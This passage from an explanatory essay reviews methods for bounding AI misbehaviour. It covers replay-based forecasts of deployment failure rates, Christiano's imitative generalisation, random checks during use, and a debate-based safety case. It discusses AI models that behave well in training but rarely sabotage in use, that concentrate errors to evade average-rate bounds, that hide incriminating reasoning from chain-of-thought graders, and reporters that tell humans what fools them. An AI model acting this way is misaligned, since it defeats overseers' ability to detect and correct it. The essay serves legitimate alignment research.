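They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models in both comparisons, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about serious risks, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as made-up facts, could largely determine Petri's ranking too.

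They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### What the replay leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it could happen ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

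Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose all the failures occur in one recognisable type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of traffic. By the rule of three, about 30,000 conversations of that type would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 30 million from all traffic. But the developer must know which type to sample, and old conversations may include no examples of a danger that comes with a new tool.

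The simulation also tests only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation came from the old model, much as the situations in an imitation-trained driving model's data came from a human's driving. If a new model encourages users' delusions slightly more with each reply, its conversations may reach situations that never arose with the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but such simulations also depend on the simulated user reacting as real people do.

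Another problem is that the same grader produces both OpenAI's forecast and the rate used to check it. If the grader misses 60% of lies each time, both rates are 60% too low and the forecast still matches the measured rate. As in document review, only an independent check of a random sample would reveal the error. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports.

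Many of the graders also depend on an honest chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended on that information, some of the decrease could be due to graders missing more misalignment.

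No outside team appears to have replicated the forecasts since June 2026, and a full replication would require OpenAI's private conversations. OpenAI has continued to publish estimates for production-like traffic, including in its system card for GPT-5.5. Outsiders could compare these estimates with the real rates if OpenAI published those after each release, but the comparison would still depend on OpenAI's sampling and grading.

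## Learning the prior: an alignment proposal built on IID sampling

OpenAI's graders could score a reply as soon as the model had written it. For many important questions, nobody can score an answer right away, because the correct answer isn't known yet or is too hard for people to check. Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Learning the prior* (2020), he proposed a way to train models for such questions while applying a neural network only to cases from the population it was trained on.

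Christiano starts with a dataset D of past questions x with known answers y, and a set D* of new questions with unknown answers. D might contain forecasts from the last few years, and D* might contain questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and apply it to D*. But many different models fit D equally well, and which one training produces depends on details of the method, such as which model it finds most easily. He describes this as an implicit prior, and a strange one, because it is very different from what a sensible person would believe after studying D.

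A colleague of his illustrated the problem with photographs of dogs. Every husky in D stands on snow, but some in D* stand on grass. The rule "white pixels in the lower half mean husky" fits D perfectly, and a network may well learn it. Even a person who didn't know what a husky looks like would find the rule absurd.

### Letting people take the step from past to future

If both sets are small, someone can study D and then answer every question in D* without a network. If only D* is too large for this, Christiano suggests paying people to answer a random sample of it, training a model f on their answers, and using f for the rest. As with the lawyers' emails, random sampling makes the labelled questions exchangeable with the others. People judge how the future will resemble the past, and the network only has to imitate them on more questions of the same kind.

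This divides the error into two parts. For yes-or-no questions,

Pr(f is wrong) ≤ Pr(f differs from the person) + Pr(the person is wrong).

A fresh random sample of 2,399 questions from D* measures the first term, how often f differs from people, to within 2.8 percentage points, by Hoeffding's inequality. The second term, how often people are wrong, stays unknown until the future arrives. If f differs from people on 3% of questions and people are wrong on 20%, f could be wrong on as many as 23%, and a larger sample would not reduce the 20%.

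One commenter asked whether this only moves the problem, since the network that imitates people has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that people can label as many questions from D* as necessary, and that networks work well then. Another commenter correctly objected that two networks with different designs would still disagree on some questions after training on the same labels. The network's own prior therefore still affects which mistakes it makes, and the random sample limits only how common they are.

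### Choosing the background text

The problem is harder when D is also too large for anyone to study. It might contain billions of examples, while a person has time to read only a few pages. Christiano proposes searching for the best few pages of background text, which he calls Z. Z might include trends, rough models of how things work, and estimates of important quantities with their uncertainty.

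People do two things with a candidate text. They judge how plausible it is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z), and they answer individual questions on the assumption that it is true. The model f(y | x, Z) learns to predict the probabilities they would give. The method then selects the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over the past questions and answers in D. Nobody ever has to consider more than one past case at a time.

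Suppose D has 100 yes-or-no questions, and people without any background text give each correct answer a probability of 0.6. The empty text then scores 100 · ln 0.6, or −51.1. Suppose also that a surprising economic theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, but people who accept it give each correct answer a probability of 0.7. The theory scores ln(0.001) + 100 · ln 0.7, or −42.6, which is higher than the empty text's score. With fewer than 45 questions, the empty text would have scored higher.

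A text that lists the 100 correct answers would make every past forecast perfect. But if people judge the questions independently, its prior probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, so its total score is −51.1, the same as the empty text's. Memorising past answers therefore does not improve the score, as long as people's priors are consistent with their forecasts.

Once the search has found the best text, Z, people use it to answer a random sample of questions from D*, and f learns from their answers. During the search, f also has to train on questions from both D and D*. Christiano told a commenter that a model trained on D alone should never be run on D*, since that would bring back the original problem. He also explained that f can't memorise the past itself, because it is trained to match what people would say given Z rather than the recorded answers. The information in D can therefore reach the forecasts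 only through Z.

The method later became known as imitative generalisation, because the network imitates the way people generalise.

Its forecasts would be no better than those of a person with some good notes, which Christiano considers a serious weakness. A network trained directly on billions of examples might predict far better, giving developers a reason to use it despite the risks. He therefore suggests making Z as large as a library, or even trillions of words that another model produces piece by piece on request. No one could read such a text, so people would need help from AI systems, through either amplification or debate. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of a model. In debate, two models argue about the answer, citing short passages from Z, and a person judges the argument. Christiano does not claim to know that either method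 would work.

### Random checks during use

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that IID sampling could not provide everything Christiano wanted. Sampling makes the questions in training and in use exchangeable, but the model still answers some while developers are adjusting it and others once people rely on it. A capable model might detect this difference, and if its aims conflicted with its developers', it could answer well in training and badly in use, even if the developers shuffled the questions thoroughly. OpenAI's measurements of evaluation awareness suggest this concern is realistic for tests that look artificial.

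Hubinger proposed checking the model's answers at random during use, and called the ability to do this verifiability. After the model answers a real question, a random draw that it can't predict determines whether a person with access to Z checks the answer. The checked answers are therefore a random sample of all its answers in use. With 2,399 of them, the operator can estimate the error rate in use to within 2.8 percentage points, regardless of how the model was trained or whether it can recognise training. This works only if people can determine the right answer, which Z is meant to make possible.

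Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, argued that this amounted to using a validation set. The operator randomly splits the deployment cases into a checked group and an unchecked group, then applies the usual IID guarantee from the checked group to the unchecked one. Shah also pointed out that a model able to predict which cases would be checked could behave well only on those. Hubinger accepted this but expected that true randomness would not be very hard to get.

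By the end they agreed that training data should resemble validation data so that the model performs well, which is a matter of capability, and that validation data should resemble the cases in use so that the score is trustworthy, which is a matter of safety.

Hubinger and Shah did not fully agree about how to check the model's answers. Hubinger wanted to let people judge from the model's answer and justification whether they would have reached the same answer themselves, which could take much less work than answering from scratch. Shah was surprised that Hubinger would rely on people being convinced only by correct answers, and Hubinger replied that debate already depends on a similar assumption. The document reviews seem to justify Shah's caution, because the check that exposed the missed documents was done by an expert who didn't know how anyone had classified them.

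### A fault too rare to see

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Christiano's proposal, raised a problem that remains even if the model can't distinguish training from use. Suppose it trains on N answers from people and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. The model could follow a policy of giving a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N). The chance that this never happens in N training answers is

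(1 − 1/(10N))^N ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%,

and the chance that it happens at least once in the 10N later answers is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%.

Training that looks perfect and a later catastrophe are independent events, and the chance of both is about 57%, even though all the cases are IID and the usual guarantees hold. With N = 10,000, the fault occurs once in 100,000 answers, but by the rule of three, 10,000 clean answers only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 30 in 100,000.

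More testing is a solution, but it requires many test answers. To rule out a catastrophe rate of 1/(10N) with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30N clean test answers, three times as many as the model will give in use. Even then, the expected number of catastrophes in use could be almost one. Lowering that bound to 0.05 would take about 60 test answers for every answer in use.

Hubinger's random checks don't solve this either. If people check 1% of answers, they have a 1% chance of checking the one that matters, and the check helps only if it happens before anyone acts on the answer. Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo that, with finite data, training could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves a small percentage of the time.

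Christiano also conceded that his method bounds only average quality, and that something else has to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. But he thought the method would still be progress, because without it people couldn't tell whether a given answer was good or bad, so they couldn't train the model to behave well even on average. With it, the remaining problem would be robustness. He confirmed that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

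In adversarial training, one approach to robustness, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers a model that performs well on the training distribution but behaves unacceptably on some input during deployment. Following Christiano, it separates the requirement that the model do well on average from the requirement that it *always* behave acceptably. Random sampling can test average performance, but always behaving acceptably is a worst-case guarantee that covers every input, including those a random sample would almost never contain.

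If particular inputs trigger a fault, a search can find it much faster than random sampling can. But if the fault is equally likely on every input, as in Kokotajlo's example, the search has no advantage over random sampling. Developers would then need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works internally.

### When a bound on the average is enough

Whether the fault Kokotajlo points out matters depends on how much harm one bad answer can do. If the model gives 100,000 answers and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss of 100 kroner, the expected total loss is 100 kroner. If a bad answer would instead lose the whole company, hardly any owner would accept the same error rate.

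The cost also affects the statistical guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the lawyers' sample because each loss was between 0 and 1. If losses can be as large as B, the margin is B times as wide. In Seldin's example, missing a fire cost 3,000,000 kroner, so with 2,399 cases the margin would be about 83,000 kroner per case, far more than the 2,000 kroner cost of a needless call to the fire brigade.

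Christiano later defined the low-stakes setting, in which average performance is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses his definition. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before developers can retrain the system. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, which means the system can't do much damage before developers correct it.

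In such a setting, developers can keep training the system on the cases it actually meets, so they don't have to anticipate every change in the population. With a perfect training objective, its total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, could stay within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T.

The shortfall per decision therefore shrinks as T grows. Suppose one decision can lose at most 100 kroner, retraining takes ten decisions and the system makes a million decisions. Leaving out the constant, the bound is 1,000,000 kroner in total, or one krone per decision. If a single decision can lose a billion kroner, the bound is 10 trillion kroner, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

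The bound resembles the one for choosing among spam filters. It is proven for convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex, so for them it is a plausible conjecture. A low-stakes setting can also be dangerous if the objective is wrong, because thousands of small harmful decisions can add up while nobody understands what the system is doing.

### Christiano's doubts about Z

Christiano later became less confident that a suitable Z exists. In a reply to a comment on *Learning the prior*, he wrote that finding one seemed really hard and might in some sense only restate the original problem. To compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain what that network would have learned from D. He now expected Z to look a lot like the network's weights, which people can't read, rather than the huge text he had imagined people exploring with help.

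*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that people will sometimes need another neural network to translate what a model knows into human language. But people can check the translator's answers only on questions they understand, and they must hope that it stays honest on the rest, which is the problem Z was supposed to avoid.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault and predicts what its camera will show. Some of its plans might let a thief replace the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the prediction model knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple situations, in which people can tell what happened.

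Two very different reporters would get perfect scores on the training set. One translates the prediction model's knowledge into human terms, and the other works out what a person watching the video would believe. They agree whenever people are right, so it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people make any mistakes in the training labels, the second reporter does better, because it copies the mistakes. After training, it would say the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person.

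The two reporters never disagree on the training population S. If they disagree on 30% of the questions in use, half the divergence between the populations in Ben-David's bound is at least 0.30. Christiano's original remedy was to have people label a random sample of the questions in use, but here people would give wrong labels to the questions on which the reporters disagree.

Researchers are still working on the problem. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define it precisely using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how an agent's decisions, observations and goals depend on one another.

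### Training that continues during use

A more recent alignment argument, by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, uses data from deployment. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Their main concern is that the agent could sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

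The developers train the agent through debate, so that honest answers earn the highest reward. They continue to evaluate every answer and action through debate during use, and they retrain the agent at regular intervals. This addresses both changes in the questions and Hubinger's concern that an agent might behave well only during training. Because training never ends, such an agent would have only the interval before the next update in which to behave differently.

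The next step is to show that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are harmful on average, and sabotage takes ten harmful actions in one run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about 1 in 9 million. But if the agent can concentrate its errors, it could take ten harmful actions in every tenth run and none in the others. The average error rate would be the same, but the chance of sabotage would be 10% per run. A bound on average risk is therefore much more reassuring when errors are independent, and an agent that intends harm has a reason to make them dependent.

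Buhl and colleagues recognise this danger. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and they reset the datacentre so that different runs can't easily coordinate. They also want each finished paper to be debated repeatedly, and would use only papers that pass every debate.

They don't think the argument is strong with current techniques. It requires evidence that the agent isn't avoiding successful strategies in training to keep the developers from reinforcing them, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. It also requires the human judgements behind the debates to be mostly right. If people make systematic mistakes, continued training will teach the agent to repeat them.

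In high-stakes settings, two of the argument's four main claims fail. If one action can cause a catastrophe, retraining comes too late and a low error rate no longer implies safety. Buhl and colleagues suggest evaluating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, which could reduce the risk further. They also hope that methods for finding contexts where a model misbehaves could produce training data that more closely resemble deployment. They are far from confident that either idea will work.

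Experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) give some reason to train a model on data close to what it produces in use. The paper studies models trained on bad behaviour together with an excuse for it, such as a statement that insecure code is for teaching. The excuse can keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversations but leave it in place in certain contexts, which an average over ordinary conversations would miss. One experiment compared training on responses the model was likely to write itself with training on less likely ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most typical set of responses and 8.7% of the time after training on the fourth most typical set. In a test with insecure code, training GPT-4.1 on its own responses removed the hidden misalignment completely when the data included the excuse, but only reduced misalignment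 when it didn't.

Another approach is to give a model good motives early on and hope that they carry over to new situations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests a version of this that adds a training stage before the final one. The extra stage helped under favourable conditions, but its effects were inconsistent for behaviours the researchers couldn't demonstrate directly, and small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override them. The main experiments used a single, fairly simple setting, and most ran only once per condition. If the result holds more widely, continued training is both more useful and more dangerous, because a few bad labels collected during use could also undo good behaviour the model had already learned.
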